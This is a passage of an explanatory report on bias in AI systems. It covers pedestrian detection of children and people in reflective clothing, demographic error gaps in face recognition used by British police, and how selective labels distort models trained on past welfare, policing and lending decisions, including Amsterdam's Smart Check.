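The gap for children is much better established, but its cause is unclear. Children may be too rare in the training images. In the test by Li and colleagues, only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label (2.9%) were children, and training images may have a similar mix. Brandão points out that about 18% of France's population is under 15, and that children are often in school when photographers are at work.

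But children are also small. At the same distance from the camera, a child 1.1 metres tall fills a box about 65% as high as that of an adult of 1.7 metres, with about 42% of the area. Detectors do worse on small boxes because they contain less detail. An invented example shows how size alone could produce the whole gap:

| | Miss rate, any age | Share of adults | Share of children |
|---|---|---|---|
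| Large boxes | 10% | 80% | 30% |
| Small boxes | 50% | 20% | 70% |

The detector misses 18% of adults (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%) and 38% of children (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50%). There is a 20-point gap even though the detector is equally likely to miss a child and an adult whose boxes are the same size.

Li and colleagues favour this explanation. They found that the boxes of children and of missed pedestrians were all small, at most 400 pixels high and 200 wide. This is consistent with an effect of size, but it does not show how often the detectors missed adults with equally small boxes.

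The simplest check would be to compare children with adults whose bounding boxes are the same height. If the gap disappeared, size would be enough to explain it. If it remained, the detectors might have had too few children to learn from, or children's proportions and movements might make them harder to recognise. The comparison would not be perfect, because a child whose box is as high as an adult's is closer to the camera than the adult.

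It would be more convincing to vary only the share of children in the training images, as Larrazabal and colleagues did with the sex ratio in chest X-rays. If the miss rate for children fell as their share rose, a shortage of examples would be at least part of the cause. If the miss rate barely changed, a sharper camera would probably help more than adding images of children.

None of these studies ran either test. Li and colleagues varied the proportions of adults and children only in the test images. They discarded up to 80% of the adults, and the gap persisted. But the detectors and the children stayed the same, so the children's miss rate could not change, and the result does not show how adding children to the training data would affect detection.

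Brandão partly controlled for size by including only people who were fairly close to the camera and not heavily hidden. A gap remained, which is some evidence that size isn't the whole explanation. But this filter removes only the smallest bounding boxes, and the remaining children are still smaller than the remaining adults.

#### Posture

Brandão also suggested that children are harder to detect because they run, play and bend down. Khoshkdahan and colleagues have since measured the effect of posture on a much larger scale, with eight detectors and 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They worked out each person's posture from the marked positions of 17 points on the body, such as the knees and elbows.

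The detectors' miss rate was on average 6.8 percentage points higher for people with straight, closed legs than for people with bent or open legs. It was 4.9 points higher for people with straight arms than for those with a bent elbow. People seen from the side, as most are when they cross in front of a car, had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than people facing away. Hiding a lower-body joint raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 points for hiding part of the head, so a person behind a parked car is particularly hard to detect.

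The detectors did better on bent knees and open legs, which does not fit the idea that running makes children hard to detect. The study did not single out people who were crouching or sitting. Straight arms had a higher miss rate than bent ones despite being three times as common in these images, which does not fit a simple rule that detectors do worst on whatever is rare, although the detectors' own training images may have had a different mix.

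The researchers then repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, about half the total. Every gap stayed in the same direction, and the average gaps for posture and viewing angle changed by less than 1.5 points. Size therefore explains little of the effect of posture. The study had no age labels, so this control does not measure how much of the gap for children comes from size.

In one comparison, the researchers tested a general-purpose detector before and after training it further on pedestrian images. At the strictest confidence setting, the gap between leg positions fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points. Training data can evidently widen such gaps as well as narrow them.

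### Braking tests

The academic detectors judge one camera image at a time, while a car records many images of the same person as it approaches. These images are far from independent, because a child who is half hidden in one is usually half hidden in the next. A detector that misses 44% of children would therefore miss the same child in ten images in a row more often than the roughly 0.03% of the time expected if the images were independent. Many robotaxis also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark. These sensors may reduce the gaps, but a child is a small target for lidar too, and Brandão warns that lidar training data can also be unrepresentative.

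Tests of complete cars avoid some of these problems. Most of them concern automatic emergency braking, a common feature in ordinary cars that stops the car if the driver fails to react to a pedestrian. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers.)

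Its researchers Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. They varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothes. One outfit had reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking person. With low-beam headlights, the cars reduced their speed before reaching the dummy by these average amounts:

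| | Black clothes | White clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, no street lighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, no street lighting | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester, either condition | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The US highway authority recommends 20 lux at crossings. Across all 167 runs, the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. The researchers chose the conditions and stopped testing some of them early when a car repeatedly failed to respond, so these figures don't estimate how often the cars would hit people on real roads.

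The failure with reflective strips is still striking, since neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for them, even under street lights. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that failed did so despite having radar.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have processed the strips as separate pieces instead of as one person. They also suspect that standard tests encourage manufacturers to design for a narrow range of appearances. The dummies in the institute's usual test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the Honda had earned a night-time rating of "advanced". Like a held-out test, a rating based on one outfit may not cover the variety of people a car will meet.

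The strips in that experiment were on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow. The American Automobile Association used a full high-visibility outfit of this kind in AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). It tested four cars at 25 mph with an adult dummy, and recorded how many times each avoided a collision in five runs:

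| | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

In AAA's 2019 test, earlier versions of these car models hit the dummy in all 16 night runs. The newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs when it wore ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 when it wore high-visibility clothes. High-visibility clothing appears to make no difference on average, but the Malibu and the Tesla did better with it, while the Honda did not brake or warn the driver in any run.

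The Honda responded in three of the five night runs with ordinary clothes and in none of the five with reflective clothing. That is a small sample, and if clothing made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance that all three responses came with ordinary clothes. The result is more credible because the Honda CR-V in the insurers' test also did not respond to reflective clothing.

Neither organisation examined the software's training data. Honda's system may have learned from too few night images of people in reflective clothing, or the bright material may overwhelm its camera. Honda could find out which by retraining the software on more of these images and repeating the test.

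## Why does face recognition make more mistakes on some groups?

Face recognition researchers have changed the mix of people in the training data and measured each group's errors, an experiment that is missing for pedestrian detectors. Governments have also tested commercial products, including the one that British police use to search for suspects.

### Scores and thresholds

Software can analyse faces for several purposes. A gender classifier labels the person in a photograph male or female. One-to-one verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, for example at an automatic border gate. One-to-many search compares one photograph, the probe, with a gallery of photographs of known people, which might hold millions of police mugshots.

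Verification and search both depend on a similarity score. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the software calculates a score for how close two lists are. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. A false match links photographs of two different people, and a false non-match fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

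Most operators apply the same score threshold to everyone, so a small difference in scores between groups can become a large difference in errors. Suppose photographs of two different people score 0.30 on average in group A and 0.40 in group B, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. Photographs of the same person average 0.90 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

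| Threshold | False matches per 100,000 pairs, group A | False matches per 100,000 pairs, group B | False non-matches, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.2 | 135 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.03 | 3.2 | 10.6% |

At a threshold of 0.70, group B has more than 40 times as many false matches as group A. Raising the threshold to 0.80 can lower group B's false match rate to the rate group A had at 0.70, but the software then rejects more than one in ten genuine pairs.

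A search gives the software many chances to make a false match. If the false match rate for a pair is f and the gallery holds N people, the chance of at least one false match when the person in the probe is absent from the gallery is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

At the 0.70 threshold, with a gallery of 1,000 people from the same group as the probe, this comes to about 3% for group A and 74% for group B. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses this formula but notes that a significant minority of search algorithms do not make N separate comparisons, so testers have to measure those algorithms' errors directly.

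### The first audits

The best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested gender classification products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. The faces were evidently not too hard to classify, but an outside audit could not establish whether the three companies had improved their training data or something else.

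People often cite these results as evidence about police searches, which use different software for a different task. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested recognition itself in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so for the other collections they compared people by country of birth, using 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

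False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In verification tests on good-quality application photographs, people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest false match rates and Eastern Europeans the lowest. With most algorithms, women had two to five times as many false matches as men. Children and elderly people also had more false matches than middle-aged adults. In the American mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates.

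For one-to-many search, NIST reported more false positives for African American women in a test on 1.6 million mugshots. However, several developers' algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives between groups, and the fairest algorithms by this measure were also among the most accurate. The large gaps in many products were therefore avoidable.

### What British police were using

NIST still tests new algorithms. *FRTE Demographics*, which NIST last updated in March 2025, uses a threshold that gives each algorithm an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. It then compares the best and worst rates among 50 groups defined by region of birth, age and sex. In slides with results up to 2026, NIST describes broad and lasting gains in accuracy but warns that old algorithms still in use pose a risk.

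The UK's Police National Database is an example of that risk. It ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Police forces search the database's roughly 19 million custody photographs about 25,000 times a month.

The test in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published that December, used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the gallery, and the software ranked the right person first in all but three of them. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were absent from the gallery. A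 false positive here is a search of this second kind that still returns somebody above the threshold. The results, in per cent, were

| Threshold | Right person returned | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
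| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 71.6 | 26.8 | 14.9 | 8.4 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was almost 100 times as high for Black women as for white women. That ratio is imprecise because the test included only 60 Black women, and their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. But the gap is much too large to be chance. A threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives but caused more misses, which were also uneven across groups. At this threshold, the software failed to return the right person in 17% of searches for Black men and 2% of searches for Asian people.

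In a police search, a false positive mainly harms the person wrongly matched in the gallery, who may become a suspect. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe, so who is harmed also depends on whom the police search for. When the laboratory adjusted its results at the 0.70 threshold to match the mix of people the police arrest, Black women's share of the false top candidates fell from 37% to 9%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of probes can matter more than the algorithm's bias. Black women were still overrepresented, making up 1% of the arrests in that calculation but 9% of the false candidates, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false candidates.

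The test conditions were also easier than those in police work. The volunteers' photographs were sharp, while the images police search with often come from security or doorbell cameras. The gallery police search is about 100 times as large as the one in the test, which gives the software far more opportunities for a false match at any given threshold.

According to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police used. Based on the laboratory's results, that rate implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database gave a false positive. The ministry said that it had bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and that police had reissued their guidance.

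Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. The chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024, but reversed this the following month because forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. These figures include both correct and false matches, so they don't show how much useful evidence the police lost. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias earlier.

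The replacement, from the French company Idemia, performed far better on the same photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the software made no errors for any group at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale. At a higher threshold, where it missed 5% of correct matches overall, it returned the right person in 95.3% of searches for Black men and 90.2% for Black women. Blurred or badly lit search photos would lower the scores of correct matches, so in practice the error-free range may be narrower or may not exist.

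In November 2026, UK police inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage. The inspectors also found that officers had uploaded search images that were blurred or showed several faces.

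Live face recognition scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex police paused their cameras after a study found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than others. A system can identify one group more often without making more false matches, if it misses fewer people from that group who are on the watchlist.

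### Does the training data cause the gaps?

Grother and colleagues tested finished products and did not try to explain the differences, but their results contain a clue. Most algorithms had high false match rates on East Asian faces, but several algorithms from China had low ones, sometimes lower than their rates on white faces.

Phillips, Jiang and colleagues had found a similar pattern earlier, in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2011). They combined the scores of eight algorithms from France, Germany and the United States, and separately those of five from China, Japan and Korea. They tested both combinations on about 3.4 million pairs of white faces and 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces. At the low false match rates that security systems need, the Western combination was more accurate on white faces and the East Asian one on East Asian faces. In a second test on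 80 pairs of young adults, which measured accuracy over all thresholds, both were more accurate on white faces, but the gap was much larger for the Western combination.

The results suggest that developers' choices matter, because if East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart, they should be harder for every algorithm. The most obvious candidate is the choice of training faces, but a company in Beijing probably also tests and tunes its software on local faces. Phillips and colleagues had no access to the training sets and called their explanation tentative. They thought all 13 algorithms had probably learned partly from a shared collection that was 70% white and 22% East Asian, which might explain why even the East Asian combination did better on white faces in the second test.

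#### Changing the share of women

In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), Albiero and colleagues tested whether balancing the training data would remove the accuracy gap between men and women. They cut down two collections of faces, including the widely used MS1MV2 (only about 27% female), until each had as many women as men and as many photographs of women as of men. They then trained a network on each collection. With both networks, the scores for same-person and different-person pairs still lay closer together for women than for men, which makes errors more likely at any threshold. The gap shrank on one set of test photographs but did not close.

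In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), they varied the share of women from 0% to 100%, with the same number of people and photographs each time. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review, reproduces the results. The figures below are the percentage of same-person pairs that the network accepted at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, for people in a collection called MORPH:

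| Women in training data | White men | White women | African American men | African American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50 | 94.94 | 99.81 | 97.88 |
| 25% | 99.21 | 96.51 | 99.78 | 98.58 |
| 50% | 99.24 | 97.45 | 99.72 | 98.44 |
| 75% | 98.59 | 97.57 | 99.43 | 98.85 |
| 100% | 90.91 | 97.71 | 94.79 | 98.35 |

A shortage of women in the training data increases errors on women. When the share of women rose from zero to half, the network wrongly rejected 2.6% of pairs of photos showing the same white woman, down from 5.1%. Training only on women lowered that rate only to 2.3%, while a network trained only on men wrongly rejected 0.5% of the equivalent pairs for white men. Something other than the number of women in the training data must therefore account for most of the gap that remains when the data is balanced.

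Leaving aside the reversed gaps that appeared when the training data included no men, the gap was smallest when women made up 75% of the data, but accuracy for men was then lower than with balanced data. These figures were measured at a fixed false match rate, so they cannot be used to tell whether women had more false matches than men. Grother and colleagues criticise this common practice because deployed systems fix the threshold instead.

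#### Changing the mix of races

Balancing training data by race has not reliably fixed the problem either. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, found that training only on African faces produced less bias than training on a racially balanced set. Mixes with extra African faces also gave more equal results than an even split. Adding more photographs of people already in the data, instead of adding new people, sometimes improved accuracy for every racial group, which suggests that variety within each person's photographs matters too.

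These experiments show that training data can widen or narrow the gaps between groups in research networks. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on Cognitec's software, so the cause of its 9.9% false positive rate for Black women is still unknown.

### Light, hair and likeness

Poor photographs cause many false non-matches. NIST notes that a camera may under-expose dark skin or over-expose fair skin, or photograph very tall or short people at an angle if nobody adjusts it for their height. The 2019 results fit this explanation. In mugshots, which police take under standard lighting, Black people had the lowest false non-match rates. In hurried border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The two collections contain different people, so this comparison is not a controlled experiment. Grother and colleagues also warn that the mugshot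 result may reflect differences in the time between photographs, since faces change with age.

Poor photography explains false matches less convincingly, because the large differences between groups persisted in good-quality portraits. NIST attributes these errors mainly to anatomical similarity between faces. It also says that an algorithm may give one group higher similarity scores because the training data included too few of its members. Both explanations can be true, because a network trained on few faces of a certain kind may not have learned the details that distinguish them from one another.

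Hair may explain part of the gap between men and women. In *Is Face Recognition Sexist?*, Albiero and Bowyer (2020) found that women's hairstyles tend to cover more of the face. When they chose test photographs with equal amounts of visible face, women no longer had the higher false non-match rate. But the software still scored pairs of different women as more similar than pairs of different men, so hair did not explain the gap in false matches. Make-up is another plausible cause, because a woman may wear it in one photograph and not in the next.

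The single threshold determines how many errors these differences in scores cause, but it does not create the differences. Separate thresholds for each group would equalise the false match rates in the invented example above. In a police search, however, somebody would first have to guess the race and sex of a stranger in a blurred picture, and a wrong guess would lead to the wrong threshold.

### Wrongful arrests

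Some police searches use no threshold and always return a fixed number of candidates. If the person being searched for is not in the gallery, every candidate is false, and an officer has to reject them all. This is difficult because the software has picked the people who look most like the suspect, perhaps out of millions. An officer who agrees that the faces look similar therefore adds little independent evidence.

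British rules treat a match as intelligence, which officers must corroborate before acting. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know this and that others made too few checks.

At least nine people, most of them Black, had been wrongfully arrested in the United States by March 2026 in documented cases linked to face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of them, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. Higher false match rates for Black people would produce this racial pattern, but it could also arise if police search for Black suspects more often. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than nine, since a suspect may never learn that the police used the software.

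An algorithm's error and police decisions both contributed to an arrest in Britain. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes how police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away after a false match. He offered evidence that he had been at work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but officers took him into custody anyway. He has filed a complaint against Thames Valley Police.

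The false match made Choudhury a suspect, but officers did not have to arrest him. They could have checked his meetings first, which would have exposed the software's mistake whatever its cause. His case alone also doesn't prove that racial bias caused the match, because an algorithm with equal error rates across groups would still make some false matches.

Choudhury's photograph was in the gallery only because the police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action but kept the photograph. They took another after the burglary arrest, and he fears it will lead to more false matches.

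## What happens when a model learns from past decisions, including its own?

Alvi Choudhury's first wrongful arrest contributed to his later false match. Past decisions have a more systematic effect on models that learn from the records of courts, banks and welfare offices. A judge finds out whether a defendant would miss a court date only by releasing them, and a welfare office finds out whether a claim contains an error only by checking it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are known only because an earlier decision-maker chose to release, approve, check or treat someone. Qian and colleagues note that the problem is called "reject inference" in credit scoring.

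### Two groups with the same error rate

Suppose a welfare office has two groups of 1,000 claimants, A and B, and 50 people in each group (5%) have made an error in their claim. The office randomly selects 100 people from A and 300 from B to check. On average, it finds 5 errors in A and 15 in B.

A developer training a model on these records must decide how to treat the 1,600 people nobody checked. Counting them as error-free gives error rates of 0.5% in group A and 1.5% in group B, so B looks three times as risky even though the true rates are equal. Leaving them out gives 5 errors in 100 checks for A and 15 in 300 for B, which is the correct rate of 5% for both.

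Leaving them out works only because the checks were random within each group. Suppose instead that caseworkers check whoever seems most suspicious, perhaps after an awkward phone call, and never record their reasons. In each group, the 100 people who seem most suspicious include 20 with errors, and the next 200 include 16. The office checks only the top 100 in A but all 300 in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
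|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 5% |
| People checked | 100 | 300 |
| *Random checks:* errors found | 5 | 15 |
| Rate if unchecked people count as error-free | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Rate among checked people | 5% | 5% |
| *Checks based on hunches:* errors found | 20 | 36 |
| Rate if unchecked people count as error-free | 2% | 3.6% |
| Rate among checked people | 20% | 12% |

When caseworkers choose whom to check based on hunches, both methods give wrong answers. Counting unchecked people as error-free makes group B look riskier, while using only the checked cases makes group A look riskier, even though the caseworkers were harder on B.

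In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) show that bias against a group can make a model trained on the resulting data more favourable to that group, which they call bias reversal. They consider police officers who search pedestrians partly on the basis of behaviour they don't record, and who search members of one group on weaker suspicion. The more biased the officers are, the more harmless people from that group they search, so a model trained on the search results rates the group as safer. Similarly, if a manager hires only outstanding Black applicants, the company's records will show that its Black employees are outstanding. However, a model inherits the bias if its developer trains it to predict whom the officers search, or counts everyone they didn't search as innocent.

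Rambachan and Roth illustrated this with records of more than 350,000 searches by New York police. They removed some searches to simulate different degrees of bias, and hid the officers' stated reasons from the models. The results matched their theory in all three cases. They assumed, however, that officers recorded the results of searches honestly, so their model leaves out the wrong labels created when an officer ignores evidence against white suspects.

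Recording the hunches would help, but it would not always be enough. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. For instance, if caseworkers never check pensioners, the records contain no pensioners' outcomes for a correction to use. The paper proposes filling in some missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision, which helps only if the experts are right.

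#### Testing a model on selective labels

Selective labels make it hard to test a model as well as to train it. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), Alexander D'Amour describes advising a company that made very small loans. When the model being tested would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the records showed whether the borrower repaid. When the model would have approved someone the officer had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Of 100 such applicants, anywhere from none to all might have defaulted.

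Lakkaraju and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a method they call contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of 100. A model can choose 10 more defendants to detain from the first judge's 90. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known, so researchers can compare them with the outcomes of the 80 whom the stricter judge released. The comparison is fair only if both judges receive similar defendants, and it gives no information about the 10 people whom the lenient judge detained.

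### Fair only in the records

Developers can adjust a model to treat groups more equally, but selective labels can make the adjustment fail. One common method sets a separate score threshold for each group so that the model approves the same share of creditworthy people in every group.

Suppose a bank has two groups of applicants, each with 100 creditworthy people whose scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100. In the past, the bank lent to all 100 in group A, but in group B it lent only to the 50 who scored above 75. The bank now wants to approve 80% of the creditworthy people in each group. Among the past borrowers in its records, a threshold of 60 for A and 80 for B meets that target. But when the bank applies these thresholds to all applicants, it approves 80 of the 100 creditworthy people in A and only 40 of the 100 in B.

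Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call the remaining gap residual unfairness. Let Δ be the share of a group's creditworthy people whom the model refuses in the records, minus the share it refuses among all applicants. The remaining gap is then

Δ_A − Δ_B.

In the example, Δ_A is 20% − 20% = 0 and Δ_B is 20% − 60% = −40 points, so the gap is 40 points even though every score is accurate. Kallus and Zhou prove that the adjusted model disadvantages group B whenever, over the range of scores where the thresholds lie, past decisions gave creditworthy people in A more benefit of the doubt than those in B.

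They tested the idea on New York's stop-and-frisk records by training a model to predict who was carrying a weapon. They adjusted the model so that, among people the police had stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then weighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct. In the weighted data, the model targeted 11% of innocent white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people.

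The gap is an estimate, because nobody knows which of the people who were never stopped were carrying weapons. The weighting also assumes that residents of a given race and precinct resemble those the police stopped there, which is doubtful because officers stop people who look suspicious to them. Still, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites similar findings from lending, where tests on approved applicants misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of lending algorithms for all applicants.

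Kallus and Zhou's conclusion seems to contradict bias reversal, but the two papers make different assumptions. Rambachan and Roth study models without a fairness adjustment, trained on decisions that depended on unrecorded information. Kallus and Zhou study the adjustment, and their lending example assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. So knowing that past decisions were biased is not enough to predict which group a new model will disadvantage.

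### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair model from past decisions. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model meant to choose which welfare applications the city's investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, so a wrong flag can do harm even if the applicant eventually receives the benefit. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. It shared its code and aggregate results with Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project's history.

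The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that this label was partly a matter of judgement.

Staff first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The city's chosen measure of fairness was the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model, in per cent:

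| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0 | 34.6 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| False positive rate | 43.9 | 25.9 |
| False discovery rate | 33.3 | 39.6 |

The model was thus about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman. (By the false discovery rate, the model looks harder on Dutch applicants. A later section explains why such measures conflict.)

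Sennay Ghebreab, a researcher whose laboratory the city consulted, pointed out that a model trained on past investigations could learn the caseworkers' biases. But when the city tested its caseworkers, they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. The model showed the opposite pattern, so learning the caseworkers' biases does not by itself explain the model's bias.

Bias reversal might explain this. If caseworkers referred Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds than non-Dutch applicants, investigators would have found fewer problems among them, and a model trained on those results would rate Dutch applicants as safer. The figures above are consistent with this explanation, since they imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the sample were worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. But the same percentages could arise if non-Dutch applicants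 really made more errors.

To correct the bias, the city reweighted its training examples. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among cases not worth investigating, it did the reverse. This made problems less common among non-Western applicants in the weighted data than in the original. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups, which is good evidence that the training data had influenced the gap. Reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates, as well as the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

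The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, claimed that the model treated most groups more equally than the existing process and chose cases better than staff did. A 2023 pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications confirmed neither claim. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

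#### Why the model flagged too many people

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the model's threshold too low, because cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. An invented model that catches 80% of true cases and has a false positive rate of 10% shows how much this matters. For 1,000 people, the results are

| | 50% are true cases | 7% are true cases |
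|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 400 | 56 |
| People wrongly flagged | 50 | 93 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 11% | 62% |

As with the pedestrian detector on the motorway, only the share of true cases, or base rate, has changed.

A low base rate also changes the meaning of a risk score. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Suppose that the training data had equal numbers of true and false cases, that a score of 0.56 meant a 56% probability in that data, and that only the base rate changed. The odds in the training data were 56 to 44, or about 1.27. With a base rate of 7%, they fall to 1.27 × 7/93 = 0.096, a probability of about 9%.

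These calculations only approximate what happened in Amsterdam. The 7% is the share of people caseworkers flagged, and the share who needed an investigation may have been different. The investigated cases were unusual in other ways, since caseworkers had chosen them. But one would expect the large excess of false flags, and a higher threshold would have reduced it.

#### Why the bias reversed

The reversal is harder to explain. Lighthouse Reports does not think the threshold accounts for it. The reweighting may have overcorrected, because the city tuned it on a sample in which about half the cases were worth investigating. But the gender gap reversed too, even though the city reweighted by nationality, not gender. Overcorrection could explain both reversals only if nationality and gender were linked among the applicants.

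The applicants may also have changed between 2021 and 2023, or staff may have judged the flagged applications differently. The pilot was biased against Dutch people and women, as the caseworkers were, but this might be a coincidence.

Part of the reversal could be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time if the true rates were equal. The available data are not precise enough to settle this. When the city reran its analyses for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report.

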